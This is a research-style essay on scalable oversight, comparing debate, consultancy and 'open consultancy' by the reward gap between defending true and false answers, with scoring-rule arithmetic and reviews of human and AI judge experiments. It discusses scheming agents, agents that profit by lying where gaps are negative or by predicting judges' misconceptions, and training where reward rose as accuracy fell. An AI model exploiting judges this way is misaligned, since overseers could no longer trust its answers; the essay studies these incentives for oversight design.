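The link between accuracy and the reward gap also depends on the reward being linear, meaning that each extra point of probability adds the same amount to the agent's reward. A reward of 1 for acceptance is linear, but log and Brier scores are not. The choice of reward can change which protocol ranks higher.

Suppose a trusting judge gives the agent's answer 0.9 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, while a sceptical judge gives it 0.3 and 0.1. In the first row of the table, these numbers are the chances that each judge accepts the answer.

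| Reward | Gap with the trusting judge (0.9 and 0.6) | Gap with the sceptical judge (0.3 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the judge accepts, 0 if not | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Log score | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Brier score | 0.30 | 0.64 |

An agent rewarded for acceptance gains more from honesty with the trusting judge. An agent rewarded with log scores gains more with the sceptical judge, because the log gap depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. That ratio is 3 for the sceptical judge (0.3 to 0.1) and 1.5 for the trusting judge (0.9 to 0.6). If positions are assigned by coin toss, the trusting judge is right 65% of the time and the sceptical judge 60%. Someone choosing the more accurate judge would therefore pick the one that gives the weaker incentive under log scores, even though true and false positions are equally likely.

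Brier scores agree with log scores in this example, which is easy to miss if one abbreviates the formula. The Brier reward for a probability p is −2(1 − p)², since the squared error is the same for both answers. Subtracting the reward for the false position from the reward for the true one gives

Brier gap = 2 × (p(true) − p(false)) × (2 − p(true) − p(false))

If the two probabilities add up to one, the last factor is 1 and the gap reduces to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)). This applies to the unaided judge and to simultaneous debate between copies. The benchmark's Brier gap of 1.235 for the unaided judge means the judge gave the true answer an average probability of about 0.81.

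In one-sided protocols the two probabilities need not add up to one, so the short formula can rank judges differently from the full formula. It gives 0.60 for the trusting judge and 0.40 for the sceptical one, reversing the order in the table. For the consultancy about the loaves, where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the short formula gives 0.20 and the full formula gives 0.06. Anyone comparing published gaps for consultancy or one-sided arguments should therefore check which formula the code uses.

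Log scores have a different weakness. If the judge lowers the probability of a false answer from 0.01 to 0.0001, the log gap grows by 4.6, even though the judge already considered the answer very unlikely. A few such verdicts can dominate an average, and a probability of zero makes the gap infinite. Developers who train on log scores can deal with this by setting a floor.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a training method with such a floor. The agent lists the possibilities it still considers open. The scoring rule spreads the probability evenly over the list and gives everything outside it a fixed log score of −m. If the agent considers the open possibilities equally likely, an accurate list is sure to score best when m exceeds 1 plus the logarithm of the total number of possibilities. With a smaller m, the agent might score better by leaving out some of the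 open possibilities.

A floor would also affect the reward gap. With a floor of −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05, an agent defending a false answer would get the same reward whether the judge gave it 0.05 or 0.0001. Refuting the answer more thoroughly would not increase the gap further, and an experimenter who used log scores without the floor would overestimate the incentive.

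Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues could reasonably use log scores for the theory and Brier scores for the results, since they were comparing protocols rather than preparing a particular training run. A developer who intends to train an agent should calculate the gap with the reward that the training will use. In Google DeepMind's experiment with competition mathematics, the reward was the share of eight verdicts in the agent's favour. That reward is linear in the chance of acceptance, p, so the right gap is p(true) − p(false). A developer training on log scores with a floor would need to apply the same floor when measuring the gap.

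If experimenters publish both probabilities for every question, other researchers can calculate the gap for any reward based on those probabilities, which they cannot do from an average Brier gap alone.

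## The case for letting the agent choose its side

The reward gap and judge accuracy in coin-toss consultancy both depend on telling the agent which answer to defend. In March 2024, Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* that developers should let the agent decide, even if it may be scheming (behaving well in training to gain power later). He reasoned that if true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, training an agent to be as convincing as possible will push it towards true answers, whatever its motives.

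During training, the agent picks a side and writes a justification. The judge reads both and estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and this estimate is the agent's reward. To answer a new question after training, the developer asks the agent which side it would defend and takes that side as the answer, without consulting the judge.

Roger points out that this is close to ordinary training on human feedback. One difference is that reward models usually score answers on more than how convincing they are. Reward models may also have memorised some of the true answers, which is impossible for questions nobody can answer yet.

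### A condition on each question

For each question, Roger compares how convincing the agent's best argument for the correct answer is with how convincing its best argument for the incorrect answer is. These correspond to p(true) and p(false) in a paired run. If the agent has both numbers, it picks the correct answer when p(true) is higher, so open consultancy gives the correct answer on exactly the questions where the reward gap is positive.

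When the agent chooses its side, only the sign of the gap between the rewards for the true and false positions matters. Log scores, Brier scores and a simple reward for acceptance can rank two judges differently, but all of them rise with the probability the judge gives the agent's side. If that probability is fixed for each side, they all give the higher reward to the same side.

In the loaves example, consultancy had the smallest gap of the four protocols, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, but an agent that has fully learned these rewards still defends 35 every time. Coin-toss consultancy does badly with the same numbers. The judge leans towards the agent's answer in both runs, so anyone who follows her verdict is right half the time. To do better, she would have to know that 0.8 is low for a true answer. Roger notes that coin-toss consultancy can be right every time only if the judge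 is calibrated in this way.

When the two probabilities are equal, open consultancy can do worse than a coin toss. The coin toss gives the right answer half the time, but a scheming agent that chooses its own side can be wrong every time without losing any reward. Roger replies that a developer who knew the judge had no useful signal on a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. He first wrote that open consultancy was always more effective than the coin-toss version, and later changed "always" to "usually".

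The judge also has to ignore that the agent chose its side. If developers trained her on exchanges with a mostly honest agent, she could learn to trust it completely. The agent would then earn the maximum reward for any answer, and the reward gap would be zero, as in OpenTrust. Roger therefore suggests training the judge on consultancies where a coin toss decides the agent's side and the correct answers are known, then having her score every later argument as if the side had been random.

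### When the agent cannot predict the judge

Roger also claims that open consultancy can beat debate, and he uses a model with noisy judgements to show how. Suppose that arguments for true answers score 0.55 on average and arguments for false answers score 0.50, but individual scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. (Roger assumes normal distributions, so a few scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1.)

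A debate between one argument for the true position and one for the false position compares two noisy scores. The true position scores 0.05 higher on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. The average difference is therefore only 0.12 standard deviations above zero, and the true position wins about 55% of the time.

The agent in open consultancy can't tell in advance which arguments will score well, so it can only compare the average rewards for each side. Since true positions average 0.55 and false ones 0.50, it earns most by always defending the truth. The noise that nearly ruins the debate slows the agent's learning but doesn't affect its choice. It would need about 290 scored arguments on each side before the two averages were likely to differ by two standard errors.

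Roger calls his assumptions somewhat unrealistic. The result depends heavily on one of them, that the agent can't predict any of the noise. Some of the variation might come from things the agent can recognise, such as the judge holding a common misconception about the subject. The agent would then defend whichever side it expected to score higher on that question. The table applies this rule to the same averages and standard deviation.

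| Share of the variation that the agent can predict | Questions on which it defends the truth |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 88% |
| 10% | 65% |
| All | 55% |

The average difference between true and false arguments is 0.05 in every row. Roger expected 2024 models to be fairly bad at predicting when a wrong answer would be easier to defend, which would make honesty the best strategy on most questions. But this incentive weakens as agents get better at predicting their judges, and an agent that could predict everything would do no better than the debate.

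When scores are unpredictable, some rewards can also favour dishonesty. Suppose an argument for the true answer gets a probability of 0.95 half the time and 0.3 the other half, while an argument for the false answer always gets 0.6. The true answer has the higher average probability (0.625), so an agent rewarded in proportion to the probability defends it. If the reward is the log of the probability, the true answer averages −0.63 and the false one −0.51, so the agent does better by lying. Roger prefers to reward the log odds, which would favour the truth here, with an average reward of 1.05 compared with 0.41.

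In another of his models, the agent supports its answer with quotations from a large collection of texts, but the judge reads only Spanish and the agent doesn't know this. A Spanish quotation for the correct side makes the judge certain, and any other quotation leaves her at 50%. If 2% of the texts are in Spanish, a debate gives the right answer 51% of the time. The agent in open consultancy should always defend the truth, in case the judge can read the text.

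His last model concerns reasoning before answering. Suppose the answer depends on a long calculation whose result nobody can guess. An agent with an assigned position has little reason to do the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result would support the other side. An agent that can choose its side can finish the calculation first and then defend the result. The judge might treat an open-ended calculation as a sign of good faith.

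Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both coin-toss consultancy and debate on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, if developers trained the agent with reinforcement learning. He gave 50% for the version with reasoning first on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. He cited experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which consultants defending the correct answer more often convinced a GPT-4-Turbo judge, which could not see the full text. This remained true when the consultants wrote several drafts and submitted the most persuasive one. But the difference in acceptance rates shrank as the number of drafts grew, so an agent that earns a fixed reward for acceptance would gain less by defending the correct answer rather than a wrong one. Roger expected the difference in log odds to grow.

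### Whether one-sided persuasion favours the truth

Akbir Khan, who led those experiments, disagreed with the argument's starting point because he saw no reason to believe that true answers are easier to defend in consultancy. He could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert judge might accept either one on its own. In a debate, the judge would see both arguments and could accept only one.

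Khan also argued that the same text may persuade a judge who reads it alone and fail once an opponent has answered it. In debate, the probabilities for the two sides add up to one, so the false side can gain only if the true side loses, whereas in consultancy both probabilities can be high. Roger's noise model assumes that putting the two arguments next to each other changes nothing, so it leaves out the interaction between them, which Khan regards as the main benefit of debate.

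If false answers are easier to defend, open consultancy also becomes worse than assigning sides at random. A scheming agent would mislead the judge at every opportunity, while random assignment makes it defend the truth half the time. Khan thought open consultancy was a better baseline for AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The main problems in AI control are a deceptive model and a limited budget for checking it. In scalable oversight, the judge also lacks the expertise to recognise a bad argument.

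Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable AIs, especially if they gained little from reasoning before they chose a side. He thought that when this starts to matter, and on which tasks, was an empirical question. He conceded that he might have overstated the advantage over coin-toss consultancy, but still thought developers should be able to identify the kinds of questions on which the judge has no signal.

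Later experiments give Khan some support. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who had questioned a consultant were right 48.8% of the time. If the consultant defended true and false statements equally often, an agent rewarded for acceptance would have a reward gap of about −0.03, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.22. The gap was 0.48 in the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues. One-sided persuasion therefore rewarded true positions much more than false ones in the human consultancies, but there was no detectable difference in the study by Carro and colleagues, where the consultant was a much more capable model than GPT-4.

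Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline. On the ARC puzzles, the agent's explanations helped judges recognise correct answers but also made them accept more incorrect ones. On the programming tasks, consultancy still did worse than debate when judges heard from a second independent consultant.

### Giving debaters the same choice

The researcher who had explained the coin toss to Roger made a different objection, that nothing in Roger's idea is specific to consultancy. In the debate training this researcher imagined, the reward for winning would also train the part of the model that decides on an answer. The agent would pick the answer it thought most likely to win and defend it against the next most likely one.

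This changes the comparison in the noise model. The 55% is how often the truth wins a single debate, whereas the 100% is how often the trained agent in open consultancy chooses the truth. A trained debater would also choose the truth every time, because it would win 55% of its debates by defending the truth and 45% by defending the false answer. Roger had not considered this use of debate and accepted the point.

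His own post contains a similar proposal called distilled debate, in which an agent predicts who would win and the developer uses the prediction as the answer. The prediction averages out noise in the judge's decisions, and a weak argument still does worse because it could be refuted. But people can't see from the prediction why one side would win, as they can from a transcript.

Roger and the researcher still disagreed about reasoning before answering. The researcher suggested that a debater could generate many chains of reasoning and use one that supports its side. Roger thought this would work well for the true side but might be a terrible way to defend a false answer, because honest reasoning rarely leads to one. He thought that for some tasks, the reasoning of an agent free to choose its side would be such strong evidence that the debate around it would hardly matter.

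### The 2024 experiment with untrained agents

Kenton and colleagues included open consultancy in their 2024 comparison, but did not train an agent to choose the more convincing side. They selected sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, so the agent's "choice" was its direct answer, whether or not that answer was easier to defend.

Open debate worked the same way. One debater, the protagonist, defended the answer the model would have given, and its opponent defended the other. On every type of task, judges agreed with the agent's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. On reading tasks, this made them more accurate in consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both protocols, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy.

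When the agent chose the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in open debate, where an opponent argued for the right one. They were somewhat less accurate in debate when the agent chose correctly. Because the agent was usually right, these small losses could outweigh the larger gains when accuracy was measured across all questions. Kenton and colleagues thought the ability to notice mistakes mattered more for training.

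When the results first appeared, Roger pointed out that weak judges would have been more accurate on some tasks if they had trusted the consultant, and the team looked for a mistake in its code. The filter had selected sessions by the weak judge's answer instead of the consultant's. After the correction, weak judges were about as accurate in open consultancy as the strong model answering alone, and more accurate than they were in open debate.

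Correcting the filter did not settle the disagreement over what the experiment measured. Roger sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes, so he was not surprised that judges accepted answers the consultant wrongly thought were true. He wanted to know whether defending what it believes is still the consultant's best strategy after training rewards it for being convincing. The team was interested in the feedback a consultant would receive from the judge. Both sides agreed that the data did not show what training would do.

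Roger suggested training a consultant that chooses its own side and checking whether it learns to defend answers it thinks are wrong. Kenton and colleagues later did something close to this with competition mathematics. A single agent chose its own answers, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

He also proposed adding a small bonus for bad answers. An agent might stay honest by luck if honesty and dishonesty earned almost the same reward, and the bonus would reveal this. The agent should stay honest only where the reward gap is larger than the bonus. In the loaves consultancy, where the log gap is 0.12, it should stay honest with a bonus of 0.1 but not with one of 0.2. The sign of the gap is enough to predict the choice of an agent that cares only about its reward, but the size shows how much extra incentive to lie the protocol can overcome.

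Prompting can bring an untrained agent closer to Roger's proposal. The prompt in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives the consultant the goal of winning, describes the judge, and has the consultant choose which of two stances it wants to defend. The model can therefore choose a stance to suit the judge, but its choice still depends on habits from earlier training.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reject open consultancy as a test of a protocol because more capable models may not choose the truth as often as current ones do.

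### Why the average gap is not enough

The benchmark summarises a protocol by its average reward gap, but an agent that chooses its side can choose differently on each question. Suppose the gap is +0.3 on 80% of questions and −0.3 on the other 20%. The average is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = +0.18, which suggests the protocol rewards honesty.

The reward scheme does favor honesty in an agent that can't tell the two kinds of question apart. Such an agent has to treat every question the same way, and it earns 0.18 more per question by always defending the truth than by always defending the false answer. An agent that can tell them apart earns more by defending the truth on the 80% of questions where the truth is rewarded more and lying on the other 20%. Each lie earns it 0.3 more than the truth would, so it averages 0.06 more per question than it would by always being honest.

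Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues have a formula for agents between these extremes, which follow the rewards imperfectly:

share of honest answers = e^(gap ÷ β) ÷ (1 + e^(gap ÷ β))

The temperature β determines how strongly the agent responds to the gap. When β is close to zero, the agent almost always picks the side with the higher reward, and when β is very large, it chooses almost at random. With β at 0.1, the agent in the example is honest on about 95% of the questions with a positive gap and 5% of those with a negative gap, or 77% of all questions. Putting the average gap of 0.18 into the formula instead gives 86%. As β approaches zero, the true rate approaches 80% while the estimate from the average gap approaches 100%, so the estimate is least accurate for agents that respond most strongly to the gap.

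A paired run produces a gap for each question, so experimenters could report the share of negative gaps without running anything new. In this example, that share is 20%, which is also how often an agent that responds perfectly to its rewards would lie.

Rewarding lies on even a small share of questions can be too risky if a single lie can cause great harm, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst gaps. Suppose one protocol has a gap of +0.3 on 99% of questions and −2 on the remaining 1%, while another has a gap of +0.1 on every question. The first has the higher average, at 0.28, but it rewards lying on one question in a hundred. If a lie there could be catastrophic, the second protocol is safer.

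Roger lists the same danger among the weaknesses that open consultancy shares with debate. Further training would eventually discourage an agent from winning with a harmful answer, but the correction could come too late if a few actions are enough to cause a catastrophe. He also lists agents that withhold good arguments and agents persuasive enough to defend true and false answers equally well.

Worst cases are harder to measure than averages. If one question in 500 has a negative gap, a random sample of 100 questions, the size of the 2025 benchmark, has an 82% chance of containing none. To find such questions, experimenters could use a larger random sample or search for them, starting with subjects on which the judge is likely to be wrong.

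The lowest gap in a sample can also result from noise. Suppose the true gap is +0.3 on all 100 questions, but run-to-run variation in the judge's answers gives each measurement a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest measured gap will then be about −0.2 on average, although honesty earns a higher reward on every question. Experimenters can check for this by repeating the paired runs on the lowest-scoring questions and using only the new results. If a gap stays negative, an agent could learn to exploit it.

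## How much honesty pays under different protocols

Roger's case for letting the agent choose its side depends on true answers earning higher rewards than false ones. Khan saw no reason to expect this when the judge hears only one side. The 2025 benchmark that introduced the reward gap tested whether they do on ten versions of four protocols.

The judge for the benchmark's 100 GSM8K problems was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model given a basic prompt. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. All four models date from 2024.

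The gaps below are averages in Brier scores, so the largest possible gap is 2.

| Protocol | Reward gap | Expected judge score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, simultaneous, 4 turns | 1.423 | −0.142 | 1.591 |
| Debate, sequential, 2 turns | 1.387 | −0.151 | 1.960 |
| Debate, simultaneous, 2 turns | 1.383 | −0.158 | 0.674 |
| Debate, sequential, 4 turns | 1.366 | −0.156 | 1.130 |
| Unaided judge | 1.235 | −0.238 | none |
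| One-sided argument | 1.229 | −0.341 | 12.063 |
| Consultancy, judge starts, 2 turns | 0.367 | −0.545 | −1.709 |
| Consultancy, agent starts, 2 turns | 0.348 | −0.562 | 6.822 |
| Consultancy, agent starts, 4 turns | 0.327 | −0.629 | 1.870 |
| Consultancy, judge starts, 4 turns | 0.283 | −0.626 | −7.164 |

All ten gaps are positive, so on average true positions earned more reward than false ones under every protocol, including consultancy. Roger's argument requires at least this. But the gaps in consultancy are at least 70% smaller than the unaided judge's, so letting the judge talk to the agent removed most of the incentive to be honest that the judge's own beliefs already provided. This is closer to what Khan expected.

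The benchmark team concluded that interaction makes a judge easier to manipulate, because agents earned high rewards in consultancy whichever side they defended. The instructions in the paper's appendix suggest another possible cause. Agents giving a one-sided argument received the same prompt as debaters, so they were told that an opponent would argue for the other answer. Consultants were told that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. Some of the drop from 1.23 to about 0.3 may come from these instructions rather than from the judge's questions. Giving the same instructions to consultants and agents making one-sided arguments would separate the two causes.

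Neither doubling the number of turns nor having the debaters speak at the same time made a significant difference to debate. The team suspected that grade-school problems were too simple for longer debates to help. For harder tasks, *When does debate help a weak judge?* similarly reports that where debate improved the judge's labels, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals left macro-F1 almost unchanged.

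### Whether accuracy would have ranked the protocols differently

The benchmark team did not publish coin-toss accuracy, which is the average probability the judge gives to the right answer when sides are assigned at random, but it can be estimated from the published gaps. The gap formula printed in the paper reduces to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)). Coin-toss accuracy is one half plus half of p(true) − p(false), so it equals one half plus a quarter of the gap. This gives 84% to 86% for debate, 81% for both the unaided judge and the one-sided argument, and 57% to 59% for consultancy.

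The conversion from the reward gap to coin-toss accuracy is linear, so coin-toss accuracy would rank the protocols in these runs in the same order as the reward gap.

This assumes that the code follows the printed formula. If it calculated the Brier reward separately for each run, the gap would also depend on how readily the judge agrees with the agent. In that case, a rough estimate that treats the averages as if they held for every question would make the one-sided argument more accurate than debate if the judge's two probabilities added up to more than about 1.12. Consultancy would still have come last, because no combination of probabilities that produces its gaps gives an accuracy above about 72%.

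The table's expected judge score also measures accuracy. It is a weighted average of the judge's Brier score against the truth over honest and dishonest runs. The weights come from the benchmark's formula for the share of honest answers, with the temperature set to 1. A gap of 1.23 gives honest runs a weight of 77%, and a gap of 0.3 gives them 57%.

Debate ranks first on this score, followed by the unaided judge, the one-sided argument and consultancy. The unaided judge scores higher (−0.238) than the one-sided argument (−0.341), although their gaps are almost equal. An agent would have had about the same reason to be honest under either protocol, but someone relying on the verdicts would have done better without the argument.

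### How precisely 100 questions measure a gap

The benchmark's table has no error intervals. A gap is an average of paired differences, one for each question, so its standard error is

standard error = s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation of the gaps across questions and n is the number of questions. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Running the same questions again reduces the noise from the judge's changing answers, but it does nothing about the luck of which questions were in the sample.

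The published averages are enough to estimate s for the unaided judge. Each question's gap is four times the judge's probability for the true answer, minus 2, so an average gap of 1.235 means that this probability was on average 0.191 below 1. The expected judge score of −0.238 means that the square of this shortfall averaged 0.119. The variance of the probability is therefore 0.119 − 0.191², or about 0.082, and its standard deviation is about 0.287. Multiplying by four gives an s of about 1.15.

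With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.115, and a 95% interval for the unaided judge runs from about 1.01 to 1.46. All four debate gaps fall inside it.

That comparison is too pessimistic, because both protocols used the same questions. If questions that are hard for the unaided judge are also hard in debate, subtracting one gap from the other on each question cancels much of the variation. The same estimate for four-turn simultaneous debate gives a standard deviation of about 0.9. The standard error of debate's lead then depends on the correlation between the two sets of gaps, which nobody can work out from the averages.

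| Number of questions | Standard error with no correlation | With a correlation of 0.5 | With a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1,600 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Debate led the unaided judge by 0.155 on average across its four versions. With 100 questions, that lead is about 1.5 standard errors if the correlation is 0.5, and a little over 2 if it is 0.8. The lead may be real, but the published figures do not establish it. Using five agents adds less precision than five independent samples would, because all five argued about the same 100 questions.

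Consultancy trails the unaided judge by at least 0.87, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if consultancy's gaps were scattered as widely as the scale permits and were uncorrelated with the unaided judge's, the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.23. In this experiment, the judge gave the agent a much weaker incentive to be honest after questioning it than before.

### Predicting the gap for stronger agents

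A developer wants to know what the gap will be for agents more capable than today's. The benchmark team tried to predict this by relating the gap to a measure of how persuasive an agent is, which they call the expected agent score:

expected agent score = q × (reward for the true answer) + (1 − q) × (reward for the false answer)

Here q is the share of questions on which the agent defends the truth. Setting q to one half gives the average reward when a coin toss decides the side. The team instead used the formula in which q rises with the gap. For each protocol, they plotted the five agents' gaps against their expected scores and fitted a line. The slope in the table is the increase in the gap per point of expected score.

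All four debate slopes are positive. The team took this as a sign, though not a guarantee, that debate will keep rewarding honesty as agents improve.

Five points are very few for such a conclusion. With five pairs of numbers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The points are also not independent, since four of them come from two Claude models, each with and without a calculator. The fitted lines are unstable too, as the slopes for consultancy range from −7.2 to 6.8 across versions that differ only in who spoke first and for how long.

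The steepest slope, for the one-sided argument, can hold only over a narrow range of scores. The gap grows by 12.06 points per point of the agent's score, so it would reach its maximum of 2 after the score had risen by 0.064 on a scale 2 points wide. A slope that steep usually means that the agents' scores hardly differed.

The arithmetic is also a problem, because the expected agent score includes the gap. Suppose two models each debate a copy of themselves, and the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 on every question in the first model's debates and 0.9 in the second's. The gaps are 1.2 and 1.6, and the team's formula gives expected agent scores of −0.36 and −0.29, so the line slopes upwards. With q fixed at one half, the scores are −0.68 and −0.82, and the line slopes downwards. Neither result shows which model is more persuasive, because a model's skill helps both sides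 when it argues against itself.

*Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, an earlier paper by part of the same team, avoided this by having seven models debate each other in a round-robin tournament. Judges were no more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Previous research had found that accuracy rose with persuasiveness on reading tasks where the judge could not see the text, but this did not hold in mathematics, where the judge sees everything but reasons less well than the debaters. This is a reason not to read much into the benchmark's positive slopes.

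*Synthetic scalable oversight* objects more broadly that empirical evaluations can't provide reassurance about superhuman problems, because their results have to be extrapolated to those problems. The usual alternative is to prove mathematically that honesty remains the best strategy, but such proofs are hard to apply to real questions.

### Making agents more persuasive

The positive trend on reading tasks came partly from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Its agents were models from 2023, but the experiment is still one of the clearest tests of how persuasive skill affects the reward for honesty. Debaters and consultants could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, while the judge could see only the passages they quoted. A tool marked each quotation that matched the text.

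The researchers made debaters more persuasive without training them by using best-of-N, a method in which a model writes N arguments and a second model picks the one a judge is most likely to accept. They built 20 debaters from four language models this way, along with a variant in which the model revised its arguments after criticism. Each debater played four matches against other debaters. All of them did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters that won more often overall. When copies of the same debater argued against each other, judges were also more accurate if the debater was stronger.

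In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy for both the correct and the incorrect answer, so lower accuracy means a consultant rewarded for acceptance gained less from arguing for the correct one. They suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, so choosing among several drafts helped more when they defended incorrect answers, because it gave them a chance to find deceptive arguments.

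With best-of-16 consultants, AI judges were right 54% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.08 for acceptance. In debate they were right 76% of the time, a gap of 0.52. Human judges were right 78% of the time in consultancy and 88% in debate, for gaps of 0.56 and 0.76.

These results support Khan's view that the comparison between two arguments accounts for much of the incentive for honesty. Roger's expectation in *Open consultancy* that the gap between acceptance rates for true and false answers would still grow in log odds could also be right. Suppose acceptance rises from 80% to 97% for true answers and from 50% to 80% for false ones. The difference falls from 30 points to 17, but the difference in log odds rises from 1.39 to 2.09. If acceptance instead rises to 90% and 75%, both differences shrink. The distinction matters to developers because they have to decide whether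 to reward acceptance or log odds.

Roger also blamed consultancy's poor accuracy mostly on noise in the judge's verdicts, which an agent choosing its side could average out. One of the team's side experiments casts some doubt on this. When they had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by about 4 points in debate but fell by up to half a point in consultancy. If random variation between readings had been the main problem, voting should have helped in consultancy too. But voting cannot remove noise that comes from the arguments themselves, since every vote is on the same transcript.

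Verified quotations explain part of truth's advantage in these experiments. When agents could argue but not quote, judges were less accurate under both protocols, because an agent defending the wrong answer could invent a story that fitted it. When agents could use only quotations, accuracy was much higher. The judge's questions also helped. Over as many as six rounds, consultants on both sides became less persuasive and accuracy rose, possibly because questioning made the judge less deferential. The benchmark shows no such benefit, since its four-turn consultancies had slightly smaller gaps than its two-turn ones.

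### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges already have a view on many important questions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They gave a verdict, spent three rounds with one or two GPT-4o agents that cited sources, then gave a second verdict. The researchers kept 448 debates and 448 consultancies. They also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

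Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Under consultancy, with a coin toss deciding the consultant's side, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Rahman and colleagues broke down the consultancies by whether the consultant, GPT-4o, was right and whether the judge had agreed with it at the start. They did not calculate the reward gap, but it can be calculated from this breakdown. After hearing from the consultant, judges accepted 84% of the correct positions and 63% of the incorrect ones, a gap of 0.21. The standard error is about 0.04, or somewhat more because each person judged several claims. Beforehand, the same judges had favoured 62% of the correct positions and 39% of the incorrect ones, a gap of 0.23. The consultant's arguments therefore raised acceptance by about the same amount whether it was right (22 points) or wrong (23 points).

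The gap also depended on where the judge started.

| Judge's first verdict | Accepted a correct consultant | Accepted an incorrect consultant | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Wrong | 75% | 81% | −0.06 |

Each row compares honest and dishonest consultants whose judges started with the same verdict, much as a paired run would. When the judge was already right, honest consultants received much higher rewards than dishonest ones. When the judge was wrong, an honest consultant had to change her mind, while a dishonest one only had to agree with her. The two then did about equally well, with a difference of −0.06 that is within one standard error of zero. An agent that could tell what its judge believed would therefore have had no incentive to correct a mistaken judge.

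To put the experiments on one scale, the next table gives the gap for an agent that earns 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise. For the benchmark, it uses the judge's average probabilities.

| Experiment | Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 benchmark | gpt-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Khan and colleagues | AI model | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
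| Rahman and colleagues | People | 0.23 to 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Debate has the largest gap in every row. Consultancy improves on the unaided judge only in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where the judge had not read the story and could trust the quotations. It made no difference on the COVID-19 claims, and it did much worse than the unaided judge on the mathematics problems, where the judge could see the whole question. This pattern suggests but does not establish that a lone agent makes honesty more rewarding when it can supply facts that the judge lacks but can verify. The experiments are few, and they differ in their agents, judges and instructions.

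### Confidence and the advantage of truth

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested one-sided persuasion, without debates, more directly in four experiments on human listeners. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at that size. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

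In the first experiment, the final conversation used the questions each participant was least confident about, and the adviser always disagreed with the participant. GPT-4.5 persuaded people of 82% of the false answers and 76% of the true ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The second experiment found no advantage for truth on such questions either.

The fourth experiment used questions on which people were about 90% confident. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, a difference of 32 points. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference of 15 points that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap between those two differences was not significant either (p = 0.27), so the experiment does not establish that truth helps language models less than it helps people.

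If the difference is real, the human advisers' own beliefs may explain some of it. When they argued against their own answer, they succeeded with 74% of the true answers and only 26% of the false ones. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. People seem to have been especially bad at defending something they thought was false. GPT-5 had less trouble with this and was more persuasive than the human advisers on both sides.

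Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and the participant could not have used the model's track record to tell whether it was right. The models succeeded with 81% of true answers and 71% of false ones. This advantage was about 1 point when the participant had been 50% confident and 17 points at 90% confidence.

Most of the change came from people who were right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted chance of talking them into the false answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who were wrong, the predicted chance of talking them into the true answer fell only from 83% to 77%. This pattern fits the COVID-19 results, where arguing for the true verdict was rewarded more than arguing for the false one only when the judge had started with the right verdict.

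These percentages are not quite reward gaps, because the adviser disagreed with the participant in every conversation. Participants who heard the true answer had therefore started out wrong, and those who heard the false one had started out right. A paired run would present both positions to the same judge, and in one of the two runs the agent would only have to confirm what she already believed. If she were confidently wrong, the honest agent would have to overcome her confidence, while the dishonest agent would benefit from it.

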